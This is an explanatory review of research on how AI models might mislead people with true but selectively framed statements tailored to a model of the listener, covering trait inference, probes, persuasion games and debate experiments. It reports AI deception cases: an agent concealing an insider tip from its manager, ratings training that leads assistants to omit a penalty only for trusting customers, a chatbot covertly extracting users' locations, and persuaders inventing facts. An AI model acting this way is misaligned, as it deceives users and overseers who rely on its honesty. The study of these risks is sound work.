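Emphasis can change while the order stays the same. *Framing Matters* (2026) defines framing effects as differences in presentation that alter people's judgment without changing the facts. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's classic 1981 experiment, participants chose how to respond to a disease threatening 600 people. When the options were to save 200 for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose to save 200. When the researchers described the same certain option as 400 deaths, only 22% chose it. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) summarizes the usual pattern, in which people prefer certainty when choosing between gains and take more risks when choosing between losses.

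The assistant can do something similar with the penalty. If the penalty is 10%, the assistant can tell customer A, who has $10,000 and needs it in two years, that they will "get back $9,000" or that they will "lose $1,000". To choose well, it needs to know what A is comparing the outcome with. If the product pays 4% a year, the assistant can tell a customer whose present account pays 3% that they would earn one percentage point more. For a customer who already earns 5%, the same comparison would make the product look like a loss, so a seller would leave it out.

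Wording can also make a risk sound larger or smaller. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 customers lose money over five years with an ordinary product, and 10 in every 1,000 with this one. The assistant can truthfully say that the product halves the risk of a loss, that it lowers the risk by one percentage point, or that for 990 customers in 1,000 the choice makes no difference to whether they lose money. "Halves the risk" is true whether the starting risk is 2% or 20%, so a customer who wrongly believes it is 20% will conclude that the product spares 10 customers in 100, ten times the real benefit. A customer who knows it is 2% will understand all three statements the same way. A misleading assistant would therefore need to know what risk the customer assumes, and would say "halves" only to people who overestimate it.

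"Halves the risk" also leaves out the starting risk, so it is partly a case of selective truth. The same is true of the summaries in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025). In that experiment, with 2,004 participants, AI search summaries stressed either the benefits or the harms of an issue, and people's attitudes moved towards the side the summary took. The size of the shift depended on how familiar participants were with the issue and how much they trusted AI. An assistant could estimate both from a conversation, but the experiment did not use them to choose the summary. Wang and colleagues also assigned the order at random, so neither experiment can show how much a listener model would add.

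### Explaining facts the listener already has

A speaker can also leave the facts unchanged and tell the listener how to interpret them. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) model a listener who already has some data and a way of interpreting it. A persuader proposes another interpretation, and the listener adopts it if it fits the data better, meaning that it makes the data more probable given the listener's prior beliefs.

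Suppose the savings product had three poor years followed by two good ones. A good product has a good year 70% of the time and a bad product 30% of the time, and the correct reading counts every year equally. The assistant can truthfully say that the manager changed after the third year, and suggest that the earlier results are therefore as uninformative as coin tosses. Or it can truthfully say that the market was weak in those three years, and suggest that in such a market good products have a poor year 50% of the time and bad ones 80% of the time. Before hearing any of this, Customer A thought the product had a 50% chance of being good, while Customer C, who is more doubtful, put the chance at 10%.

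| Reading of the five years | Fit for A | A's belief if A adopts it | Fit for C | C's belief if C adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts | 2.2% | 30% | 2.9% | 5% |
| The manager changed | 3.6% | 84% | 1.6% | 38% |
| The market was weak | 5.4% | 57% | 4.8% | 13% |

A accepts the story about the manager, and A's belief rises from 30% to 84%. C rejects that story because it fits worse than C's current explanation. C accepts the story about the market, but C's belief rises only from 5% to 13%. If the assistant tells both customers the same story, the highest average belief it can produce is 45%, with the story about the manager. If it tells each customer the story that works best on them, the average is 49%. To choose those stories, it needs to know what each customer believed beforehand and how each now explains the data.

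The table also shows the theory's trade-off between fitting the data and moving belief. The market story fits best for A but moves A's belief less, because a reading that makes the poor years unsurprising also gives them less weight as evidence. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that competition pushes persuaders towards better-fitting readings, which tends to neutralize the data's effect on beliefs, and that a persuader with several listeners does better with tailored, private messages. In the example, privacy matters because A would prefer the market story if A heard it, and A's belief would drop from 84% to 57%.

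Knowing the truth doesn't necessarily protect a listener. Listener A started with the right reading and gave it up for one that fit the data better. But a new reading can also correct a mistaken one. To separate these effects, Schwartzstein and Sunderam, in their *Online Appendix*, split the effect of persuasion on a listener's payoff into two components. The information component is what the listener would gain by moving from their own reading to the true one. The framing component is the further change in payoff from moving from the true reading to the persuader's, and it is the part that corresponds to misleading. It can't be positive on average, because no reading leads to better decisions than the true one.

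The theory depends on people dropping the reading that fits worse. If A had first thought the right reading and the story about the manager equally likely, and had weighed them by how well they fit, A would have ended at 64% instead of 84%. In experiments, Aina and Schneider (2026, *Weighting Competing Models*) found that the most common rule was to give full weight to the best-fitting reading. Some participants gave weight to more than one reading, as Bayes' rule requires, but often in a biased way. These biases frequently made them more certain of a conclusion whatever the data showed.

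## How does an AI system learn what a particular listener believes?

In the savings example, the assistant started with the information that customer A cared about charges and customer C was doubtful. In practice, customers sometimes supply this information themselves, for instance by typing "I hate paying fees" in the first message. Otherwise the system has to infer it from indirect evidence. Researchers have mostly measured how well systems infer traits such as age, sex or political party, which are only clues to what someone believes but are much easier to check than beliefs.

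### Traits from ordinary writing

In an example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 inferred from a single comment that a Reddit user probably lived in Melbourne. The user had complained of being stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn", a manoeuvre common there. The study gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for up to eight attributes of each user, including age, location, occupation and income. GPT-4 was the most accurate, and its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, ranging from 98% for sex to 63% for income.

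The researchers made the answer key by reading the same profiles as the models, and they kept only the labels they were at least "quite certain" of. So the 85.5% measures agreement with careful human readers about people whose comments contained clear clues. It doesn't show how the models would do with someone whose comments contain few clues. Even after software blanked out obvious clues such as places, ages and organizations, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

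A chatbot can also ask questions, which a reader of old comments can't. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot that made pleasant conversation while secretly trying to find out where a user lived and their age and sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who had instructions not to reveal this information. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guess was right 59% of the time. Real people might be more or less guarded than the users GPT-4 played.

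Staab and colleagues did not publish the Reddit profiles they studied because the information is sensitive. *SPARC* (2026) describes a public substitute, SynthPAI, which contains over 7,800 comments that language models wrote while playing invented people. Its creators checked their conclusions against real data, but if a model writes a character from stereotypes, that character's traits may still be easier for another model to guess than a real person's.

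In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could guess real people's political party from what they wrote online. They used 3,511 users of the debating site Debate.org who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats. They also used about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments were popular in a conservative or a Democratic forum, and assumed that these users belonged to the matching party. Two models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, guessed each author's party from one text at a time, and the researchers then pooled the guesses for each user. They scored the guesses with F1, which is roughly the share of correct guesses in this case because the two parties are about equally common. Random guessing scores 0.5.

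| What GPT-4o read | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| A user's texts on non-political topics, pooled | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| A user's political texts, pooled | 0.75 | 0.83 |

In the savings example, tailoring to every customer beat the generic message only if the assistant identified more than two thirds of them correctly. A guess from one text would fall just short of that threshold, but the pooled guesses would exceed it. The Reddit figures probably overstate how well the model would identify the average voter, since people who win approval in partisan forums are likely to be easier to place. Accuracy also depends on the topic. On Debate.org, text about religion predicted a user's party almost as well as text about politics did, at 0.74, but text about sports and music predicted it much less well.

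The comparison also assumes that knowing a trait is as good as knowing what persuades the person. Suppose three quarters of older customers care most about charges, and three quarters of younger ones care most about past returns. An assistant that guesses the age group correctly 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to what customers care about, picks the right fact for 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65% of them. That is again below two thirds, and knowing every customer's age group would raise it only to 75%. A customer's remark about hating fees is more useful than a good guess at their age.

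The results are better, though, for an assistant that tailors only when it is confident. Lee and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. GPT-4o did no better than chance on the texts where it was least confident and scored above 0.8 on those where it was most confident. But confidence ratings may be less reliable elsewhere. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six frontier models, reports that the models misjudged an author's age, that their confidence did not match their accuracy, and that they did not correct the mistake when explaining themselves.

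### Earlier conversations and linked accounts

A chatbot with a memory feature carries information from one conversation into later ones, for example as saved notes about the user. In the table above, GPT-4o's score on non-political Reddit writing rose from 0.61 on one text to 0.80 when the researchers pooled the texts and counted only its most confident guesses, which gives some idea of what memory could add. An assistant that remembers a year of conversations has more chances to come across a revealing remark.

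Many conversations, however, reveal nothing about the listener's beliefs. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), a chatbot talked with participants and then described their political views, and the participants rated the descriptions. One description, "pragmatic and focused on evidence-based decision-making", would fit almost anyone who had asked for help with a report. In another response, the chatbot said it had no basis for a guess. That response is more useful to a speaker deciding whether to tailor a message, because it identifies a listener who should get the generic version.

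A model's picture of a listener starts from what it expects of people in general. The listener's earlier requests can also change how the model interprets a new one, but a strong enough expectation can outweigh them. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of one model, Qwen3-32B, on invented articles about how people use AI. In one set of articles most users wanted to exploit others, and in the other sets they had harmless motives. The copy trained on the exploitation articles attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies and the original model. The copies then judged ambiguous requests, each preceded by five earlier requests from the same fictional user. Among the copies trained on harmless motives, a suspicious history made them 26 to 29 percentage points more likely to see bad intent than a well-meaning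 history did. The history made no difference to the copy trained on the exploitation articles, probably because it already saw bad intent in 99% of ambiguous requests.

Linked accounts give an AI system information that the user never typed into the chat. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 on people who had reported their own characteristics in a survey. With one method, which relied on the person's handle on the social network X, both models were more than 50% accurate on age, gender, class and politics, except o3 on politics. Random guessing would be about 50% accurate on gender, which had two options, and 33% on politics, which had three (liberal, moderate and conservative).

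Sometimes the system is told who the listener is. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues point out in *user awareness in frontier models* that coding tools such as Claude Code put the user's email address directly into the text the model processes. When that information pointed to a particular AI researcher, some models expressed less confidence about their own behaviour and were less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. The effects varied between models and between researchers. Very few bank customers are well known enough for a model to have learned about them in training, so for most people an email address would be useful mainly as a link to other records.

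Identifying a listener matters only if it changes what the system writes. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) described invented users to ChatGPT without stating their politics. When a user's other details suggested a Republican or a Democrat, the answers still tended to match the views of that party's voters, though the paper allows for some randomness in the answers.

### The model of the user inside the network

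Answers like these show that a system reacts to the user, but they don't show how it represents the user. To find out, researchers look at activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a label, such as "older adult", from those numbers.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model, using thousands of conversations in which language models played the users. On conversations not used in training, the probes identified users' age, gender, education and social class with 94% to 98% accuracy. The researchers then built TalkTuner, a chat window that showed these guesses during the conversation, and let 19 people use it. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the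 time on average.

The study shows that the probes picked up something about real users, but not that they could tell these users apart. All 19 participants had a college degree, at least 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women, so a panel that always read "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right at least 82% of the time. The probes were also less accurate for women than for men, at 59% against 70% over all turns.

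Chen and colleagues got a stronger result by changing the model's activations. Pushing them towards "low social class" or "high social class" could make the model answer the same question as if for a different person. GPT-4 could tell which answer went with which setting for at least 28 of 30 questions on each trait. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first offered direct and connecting flights, but with the user set to low social class, it claimed that there were no direct flights. That claim is false, so it isn't an example of misleading with the truth, but it shows that the model's guess about the user affects which options it tells the user about.

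Other researchers have since recovered traits without seeing any text. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes a program that estimated the ages of 300 synthetic authors using only values from a model's internal state. Its average error was 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, come closer to a listener model in the sense that matters for misleading, because their 13 attributes include whether the user trusts AI, is looking for the truth or for confirmation, and prefers anecdotes or data. Their method has three steps, which they applied to three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters:

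1. They let a model read a conversation and asked it multiple-choice questions about the user.
2. They compressed its activations at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers.
3. They inserted those numbers into a second copy of the model, which had not seen the conversation, and adjusted the compression until the copy gave the same answers as the first.

Editing the 128 numbers changed how the model described the user. In Llama 3.1 8B, an edit aimed at one attribute flipped 78% of the answers about it, compared with 13% for a random edit. The targeted edit also flipped 37% of the answers about other attributes, so changing one attribute alone is difficult.

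Holmov and colleagues also tested probes trained the older way, on prompts in which the user states the trait or gives a stereotyped cue. These scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts but only about 0.4 on ordinary conversations. Probes trained on ordinary conversations scored about 0.7 on that kind of conversation. The high scores in earlier work therefore look less meaningful, though the role-played conversations in TalkTuner were more natural than a stated cue. These tests compared the probes' answers with the model's own description of the user, so a probe that scores 0.7 often reads the model correctly, but the model may still be wrong about the person.

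The researchers averaged the users' numbers and found that most users were close to the average. The models classified the average user as a middle-income European man with no political leaning, though with low confidence. If a user reveals little, a system like this would give them nearly the same answer it would give that average user.

### Training on people's reactions

A system can learn about listeners without being given a description of them if training rewards it for what they like. Companies can train a model on users' ratings by making replies that got good ratings more likely. Williams and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to behave manipulatively only towards the users who were open to it. Because the users were simulated, the study shows that such training can produce this behavior but doesn't show how often it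 happens in products.

No one has to give the model a goal of misleading people for this to happen. Suppose 90% of the bank's customers are careful and already suspect a penalty, and 10% are trusting. Careful customers dislike an answer that skips the penalty, while trusting ones prefer it because it is simpler and more encouraging. The entries are the shares of customers who click "thumbs up":

| The assistant's answer | Careful customers | Trusting customers | All customers |
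|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the penalty to everyone | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Leaves it out for everyone | 40% | 80% | 44% |
| Leaves it out only for trusting customers | 60% | 80% | 62% |

If the assistant can't tell the customers apart, training on ratings favours mentioning the penalty. If trusting customers write differently, training can produce the behaviour in the last row by linking the short answer to that style of writing. The process takes no account of the customer's interests or the truth about the product. Customers rate the answer within seconds, but the penalty only matters when they try to take the money out. Ratings collected two years later might well teach the assistant to mention the penalty to trusting customers too.

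With these numbers, leaving out the penalty is worthwhile once the chance that a customer is trusting exceeds 40%, not two thirds. But only one customer in ten is trusting initially, so a cue must be more than six times as common among trusting customers as among careful ones to raise that chance above 40%. A rare kind of listener is therefore worth targeting only if something in their messages clearly distinguishes them.

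### Whether the recipient already knows

A listener model should also include what the listener has already found out. If customer A has read the terms, leaving out the penalty is unlikely to fool A and may annoy them. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tests whether a language model's preference for concealment depends on what the listener already knows. The model plays Alpha, a trading system that receives a confidential tip about a merger, buys shares and later answers a question from its manager, Amy. In one version, the prompt says that Amy knows only what Alpha reports about the trade. In the other, it says she has already seen the tip and knows that Alpha received it early.

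Shkolnikov measured the probability the model gave to the concealing answer, compared with the truthful one, before it picked either. The rules in the prompt made no difference to the trade's profits whichever answer Alpha gave. When Amy didn't already know, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma 4 26B and 13 points higher in Qwen 3.6 27B. These averages hide a large difference between two ways of asking:

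| Wording of Amy's question | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, such as whether non-public information reached Alpha before the announcement | 59 points | 25 points |
| Negative, such as whether the merger was unknown to Alpha until the announcement | 8 points | 1 point |

The effect in Qwen almost disappears with the negative questions. The wording should matter much less than this if the models were concealing the tip because Amy could still be fooled. The prompt that tells the model Amy knows about the tip also repeats that Alpha received it, which could make the truthful answer more likely for reasons unrelated to Amy. Shkolnikov ran a follow-up that varied which records Amy held and whether she would read the report. The first run failed its own checks, and the second did not establish that the models were responding to what the report could make Amy believe.

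Instructions had a larger effect than Amy's knowledge. In another experiment, telling Alpha to credit the trade to public analysis and not to mention the source raised the preference for concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, compared with giving it only a motive to hide the tip. In both experiments, the concealing answer was a false yes or no, so the models had no option to mislead Amy with a true statement. In the experiment on Amy's knowledge, the prompt included what she knew, so the models didn't have to infer it.

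## Can language models choose what to disclose to suit one listener?

In Shkolnikov's experiments, Alpha could only confirm or deny that it had received the tip. A better test of selective truth would let a model choose among several true statements and make the right choice depend on the listener. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) introduced such a test, a game called MindGames, in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*

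Theory of mind is the ability to understand people's behaviour in terms of what they believe and want. In a classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, someone moves it to a box, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. Language models have passed versions of this test, but they have often failed when the story was changed slightly. Moore and colleagues also point out that a test-taker can answer correctly just by applying the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. MindGames tests planning theory of mind, which means working out what someone believes and wants, then choosing what to tell them in order to change it.

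### One game

A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals, for example on how to develop language models. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged each of three things, such as safety, development speed and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, and the target knows five. The target likes, dislikes or doesn't care about each of the three things, and prefers the proposal with the most effects in its favour.

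In the example in Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, the persuader wants proposal A, and the target likes safety, speed and trust. The target doesn't know that A speeds up development, that C makes the models less safe, or that B both speeds up development and raises trust. The table gives each proposal's score in the target's eyes, counting from A's score at the start:

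| What the persuader has disclosed | A | B | C | The target chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development, and C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Both of those facts, and B's effects on speed and trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The researchers generated every game to follow this pattern. To win, the persuader has to disclose two particular facts and withhold two others. Praising A alone only ties it with C, and the bot playing the target in the first experiment keeps its earlier choice in a tie. If the persuader discloses everything, the target chooses B. A persuader who disclosed facts at random would win at most 7.5% of the time.

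The game has two versions. In the revealed version, the persuader can see what the target knows and likes, and could win with a single message. This tests whether the persuader can use a listener model. In the hidden version, the persuader has to find out what the target knows and likes during the conversation, which tests whether it can also build that model.

### Persuading a bot

The bot answers truthfully about its information and preferences, but only when asked. It treats the facts it is given as true and picks the best proposal on that basis, so charm and rhetoric have no effect on it. The persuader in the 2026 paper was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Such models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. o3 played about 200 games in each version. The researchers compared these with games from the 2025 paper, played by 124 people who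 were recruited online and offered a one-dollar bonus for each win.

o3 won 65% of the revealed games, while people won 22%. In the hidden games, o3 won 6%, which is no better than disclosing facts at random, and people won 29%. Both gaps between o3 and people are much too large to be due to chance.

o3 did ask questions in the hidden games, 4.7 per game on average compared with 6.1 for people. But it also disclosed 5.3 facts per game, compared with 2.5 for people. Five different facts picked at random would include at least one of the two that the persuader must keep back five times out of six.

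Moore and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025 with o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. It won 78% of revealed games but was 11 percentage points behind people in hidden ones. It disclosed about 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with about 0.5 for people. In about an eighth of hidden games, it disclosed so much that the bot settled permanently on its own best proposal, which almost never happened in revealed games. People improved as the conversation went on, from no wins after one message to a 29% win rate after eight, while the models did about as well with one message as with eight.

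Some language models also had difficulty using a listener model. GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models won 20% or less of the revealed games, even though they could see what the bot knew and wanted. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, won about 70%. People did no better in revealed games than in hidden ones, perhaps because a player has to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information. Some people won every game and others won none.

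### Why the models failed to ask

Moore and colleagues conclude that people have a causal model of other minds, in which beliefs and desires produce behaviour, while o3 relies on learned associations between cues and persuasive moves. Such associations would be enough when the model can already see the target's preferences. It would only have to match those preferences to the facts it holds, and would not need to notice that it lacked information about the target.

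They acknowledge that their results don't establish this. o3 may be bad at planning over several steps or at tracking what each player knows. The bot is also an unusual conversation partner because it never volunteers information, and language models learn mostly from conversations between people who do. There may also be measurement error, since another model, GPT-4o, identified for the bot which facts each message contained. In a check of 74 messages, a human rater thought 34 disclosed something, and GPT-4o missed 8 of those.

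Moore and colleagues' 2025 paper gives some evidence that the models' difficulty is in starting to ask questions. They tested o1-preview on several altered versions of the hidden game, with 20 games of each. A hint that it could ask about the target's preferences didn't help. Showing it a perfectly played game raised its success rate to 60%. Making it choose its moves from a menu of questions and disclosures raised the rate to 80%, about the same as when it knew the target's mental state from the start. DeepSeek-R1 improved only with the menu, and the models without reasoning didn't improve at all.

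o1-preview could build a model of its listener and use it, but usually didn't unless the game's format prompted it to. A company could easily get around this. For example, a bank could have its assistant start every chat by asking what the customer is looking for, or could give it the customer's records.

### Persuading people

Moore and colleagues then replaced the bot with people. In the second experiment, targets played a role, with preferences that the researchers assigned to them, and earned a dollar each time they chose the best proposal. In the third experiment, targets kept their own preferences, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table includes the bot for comparison, with the number of games in brackets:

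| Target | Version | o3's wins | Human persuaders' wins | Is the difference significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 6% (about 200) | 29% (202) | Yes |
| Bot | Revealed | 65% (about 200) | 22% (199) | Yes |
| People playing a role | Hidden | 51% (43) | 34% (44) | No |
| People playing a role | Revealed | 66% (35) | 35% (62) | Yes |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% (23) | 37% (57) | No |
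| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% (18) | 54% (48) | Yes, but only narrowly after allowing for the number of tests it is not |

The researchers aimed for 100 games in each group but ended up with far fewer because they dropped every game in which the target's first choice, before any messages, didn't match the target's preferences. This removed about half of the completed games in the second experiment and 61% in the third. The 94% in the last row is 17 wins in the 18 games left from the original 83.

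They also repeated the analysis with the dropped games included. o3's lead over people in the revealed games held up in both experiments, but its improvement from 43% to 94% when it could see the target's preferences was no longer significant. That comparison matters most for judging the value of a listener model, since it compares the same persuader with and without one. The improvement in the role-playing games, from 51% to 66%, wasn't significant either. The evidence that a listener model helped o3 is therefore strong for the bot but weak for people.

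The 7.5% benchmark is also less useful with human targets. Someone who picked a proposal at random after the chat would choose the persuader's a third of the time. Human persuaders won 34% to 37% of the time in three of their four groups with human targets. The experiments had no group of targets who chatted without anyone trying to persuade them, so some of these wins may not be due to persuasion.

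### How o3 won people over

The researchers worked out what the bot would have chosen if it had heard the facts that persuaders disclosed to people in the role-playing games. In the hidden games, o3 won over 51% of people, but its disclosures would have won over the bot 2% of the time. In the revealed games, the figures were 66% and 17%. Human persuaders won over 34% of people in the hidden games and 35% in the revealed games, but their disclosures would have won over the bot in 2% and 0% of those games, respectively. Most of these wins therefore came from something other than disclosing exactly the right facts.

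Ties between options explain part of the gap. In the example game, a target who learns only that A speeds up development will rate A and C equally. The bot sticks with C, but a person may switch to A to be agreeable, since A seems no worse. In 20% of the role-playing games, the human target and the bot would have made different choices that looked equally good given what the target knew.

People also volunteer information. A target who asks, "Which option should I pick to maximize environmental benefits?" tells the persuader what matters to them. o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game in the hidden role-playing games, compared with 1.6 for human persuaders, yet it asked 2.2 per game when it could already see the answers. But as Moore and colleagues note, people's openness can't be the whole explanation, because if o3 had used what people told it to choose the right facts, those facts would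 have persuaded the bot as well.

Their preferred explanation is that o3 succeeds by giving people a lot of information, whether or not it fits the listener. In the role-playing games, o3 disclosed more than twice as many facts as human persuaders (4.4 compared with 1.9 in the hidden version). But their analysis gives this explanation little support. Persuaders were not significantly more likely to win games in which they disclosed more distinct facts, and in the role-playing games longer messages were associated with fewer wins. The samples are small, and studies of political persuasion have tested the effect of information more directly.

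o3 also added details that were not in the game. The game says only whether a proposal raises or lowers something, such as the range of school meals. In one conversation, o3 told a target that the extra meal options in a rival proposal would cause 15–20% more food waste, and that studies showed too much choice leads children to pick less healthy food. The target began by favouring the rival proposal and ended up agreeing with o3. In another conversation, about ocean energy, o3 described a 2% royalty for local towns and turbines that double as artificial reefs. Its wins over people are therefore not a clean measure of what selective truth can do.

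Persuaders who are free to lie rarely mislead using only true statements. In experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models made false statements in 51% of conversations and misleading but technically true ones in 37%. Across human and AI persuaders, only 51 of 3,563 conversations (1.4%) contained misleading statements but no false ones. These figures are rough because raters agreed less about what counted as misleading than about anything else they labelled.

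### Were the targets misled?

In the example game, C's true score is 0, A's is 1 and B's is 2. If the persuader succeeds, the target switches from C to A. With full disclosure, it would have chosen B. The persuader has therefore misled the target while improving its choice. This isn't true of every game, because the rules for generating games don't require the persuader's proposal to be better for the target than its first choice.

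In the role-playing games, Moore and colleagues compared people's choices with those the bot would have made given the same facts. In 19% of games the person's choice was actually better for them, and the bot's choice was never better. They take this as evidence that o3 did not win because people reasoned badly. But the bot had heard the same selected facts, so the comparison doesn't show how people would have chosen if they had known everything. Targets' bonuses averaged only $0.09, compared with $0.55 for persuaders. Since targets earned a dollar for each best choice, few of them seem to have found the best proposal.

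Targets may also have been more trusting than a bank's customers would be, because their instructions told them to listen to the other player to help them choose. A customer who suspects a sales pitch might have asked what the persuader was leaving out.

### Newer models and other tasks

The newest model Moore and colleagues tested was o3. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a related task without conversation. The model receives a goal, such as making one character wrongly believe that a coffee machine is in the kitchen. It can move objects and send characters in and out of rooms. For example, it could let the character see the machine in the kitchen, send him out, and then move the machine. Everything he saw was real, but he ends up with a false belief because he didn't see the move, much as a listener can be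 misled by true statements that leave something out.

The researchers also turned each task into questions about a finished story, asking for instance where a character thinks an object is. These are the results on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief:

| Model | Brought about the belief | Answered the questions correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
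| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |

Three of the models were much better at describing beliefs than at producing them. GPT-5 was about equally good at both and the only model to beat the 40 human participants, whose results varied less from one setting to another. All the models and the people were better at producing true beliefs than false ones, although Slater and colleagues note that the difference was much smaller for GPT-5.

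GPT-5's results suggest that at least one newer model is better at planning what others will come to believe. They don't show whether it would ask the right questions in MindGames, because in the test GPT-5 took, the model controls where the characters go and everything they see, so it never has to find out what they think.

Choosing what to tell one recipient is harder when others are listening. *SNEAK* (2026) tests whether a model can write a message that is useful to a collaborator without revealing much to others. Current models often struggled, and their most useful messages tended to reveal a lot to everyone else too. A model in a private chat doesn't have this problem because only one person is listening.

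*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) has the task closest to the bank example. Models write a short summary to help a particular person decide whether to take an option. Each of the 160 scenarios describes the person's circumstances and gives six facts, three for the option and three against it for that person. In one version, the model has to summarize the facts neutrally. In the other, it works for an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to invest.

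The institution's goal hardly changed which facts the models included, but it did change their order and wording. Across 12 model setups, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4, the summaries written with a goal contained about 99% of both the favourable and the unfavourable facts. In pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, the favourable one came first about 11 percentage points more often. All 12 setups also used more favourable wording, such as "just $8,900" for a maximum cost of $8,900. The wording scores depend on the judgment of another language model.

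This high inclusion rate is reassuring, but a summary has room for six facts, and the instructions didn't tell the models to omit any. A persuader in MindGames has to omit some to win. Giannouris and colleagues also kept the recipient the same in both versions of each scenario, so their results show how a goal changes a summary, but not whether a model would slant the same facts differently for different customers.

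## Does personalization make language models more persuasive?

Most researchers who study personalization reverse the approach of Giannouris and colleagues. They fix the model's goal, give the model information about the listener, and measure how far the listener's opinion moves. Their experiments concern the third link in the chain, the effect on the listener, but they measure persuasion rather than the accuracy of what people end up believing. To show that personalization makes a message more persuasive, an experiment has to compare the tailored message with a good generic one. Some of the most striking results come from other comparisons, such as one between an AI and a human.

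### Debates with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran 600 short online debates with 900 participants, on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to argue for or against the proposition, and paired them with either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these details to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

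The table shows how much each kind of opponent changed the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side. The baseline is a debate between two people who know nothing about each other.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
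| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81% figure compares GPT-4 that had personal data with humans who had none, so it combines the effect of personalization with any advantage GPT-4 has over humans even without personal data. It is also an increase in the odds of reaching a given level of agreement, not in the number of people persuaded. If half of those who debate an uninformed human end up at or above that level, 81% higher odds mean that 64% of those who debate the informed GPT-4 do. If only 20% do so with the human, the figure for GPT-4 is 31%.

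Comparing the first two rows isolates the effect of personalization. GPT-4 with personal data had 49% higher odds than GPT-4 without it (1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.49), enough to raise a 50% probability to about 60%. Salvi and colleagues first reported a P value of 0.04 for this difference and concluded that GPT-4 with personal data strongly outperformed GPT-4 without it. (A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if personalization had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.) Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) later reported in *Author Correction* that they had made a calculation error and that the correct P value is 0.07. The confidence interval for the change in odds runs from −3% to +128%, so the data are compatible with both no gain and a very large one.

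Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had already reported a figure of 81.7%, from 820 people, in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. The published study appears to add only the 40 debates that were still missing then, so the two figures are not independent evidence.

The debate format may have favored tailoring. GPT-4's instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage, so it could make very few arguments, and in the savings example a listener model helped most when the assistant could mention only one fact. The baseline was also unusual, because participants tended to move away from their opponent and towards the side they had just argued, except when they debated a GPT-4 that had their personal data. So when GPT-4 had personal data, its advantage over people came partly from avoiding this backlash.

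### Ads for extraverts

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported that personalized messages were significantly more influential in seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. In the first study, they had a version of GPT-3 write one iPhone ad for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone reserved and quiet, and did the same for three other personality traits. Then 120 people took a personality test and said which ad in each pair they found more effective. Extraverts leaned towards the extravert's ad, and the same was true for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness.

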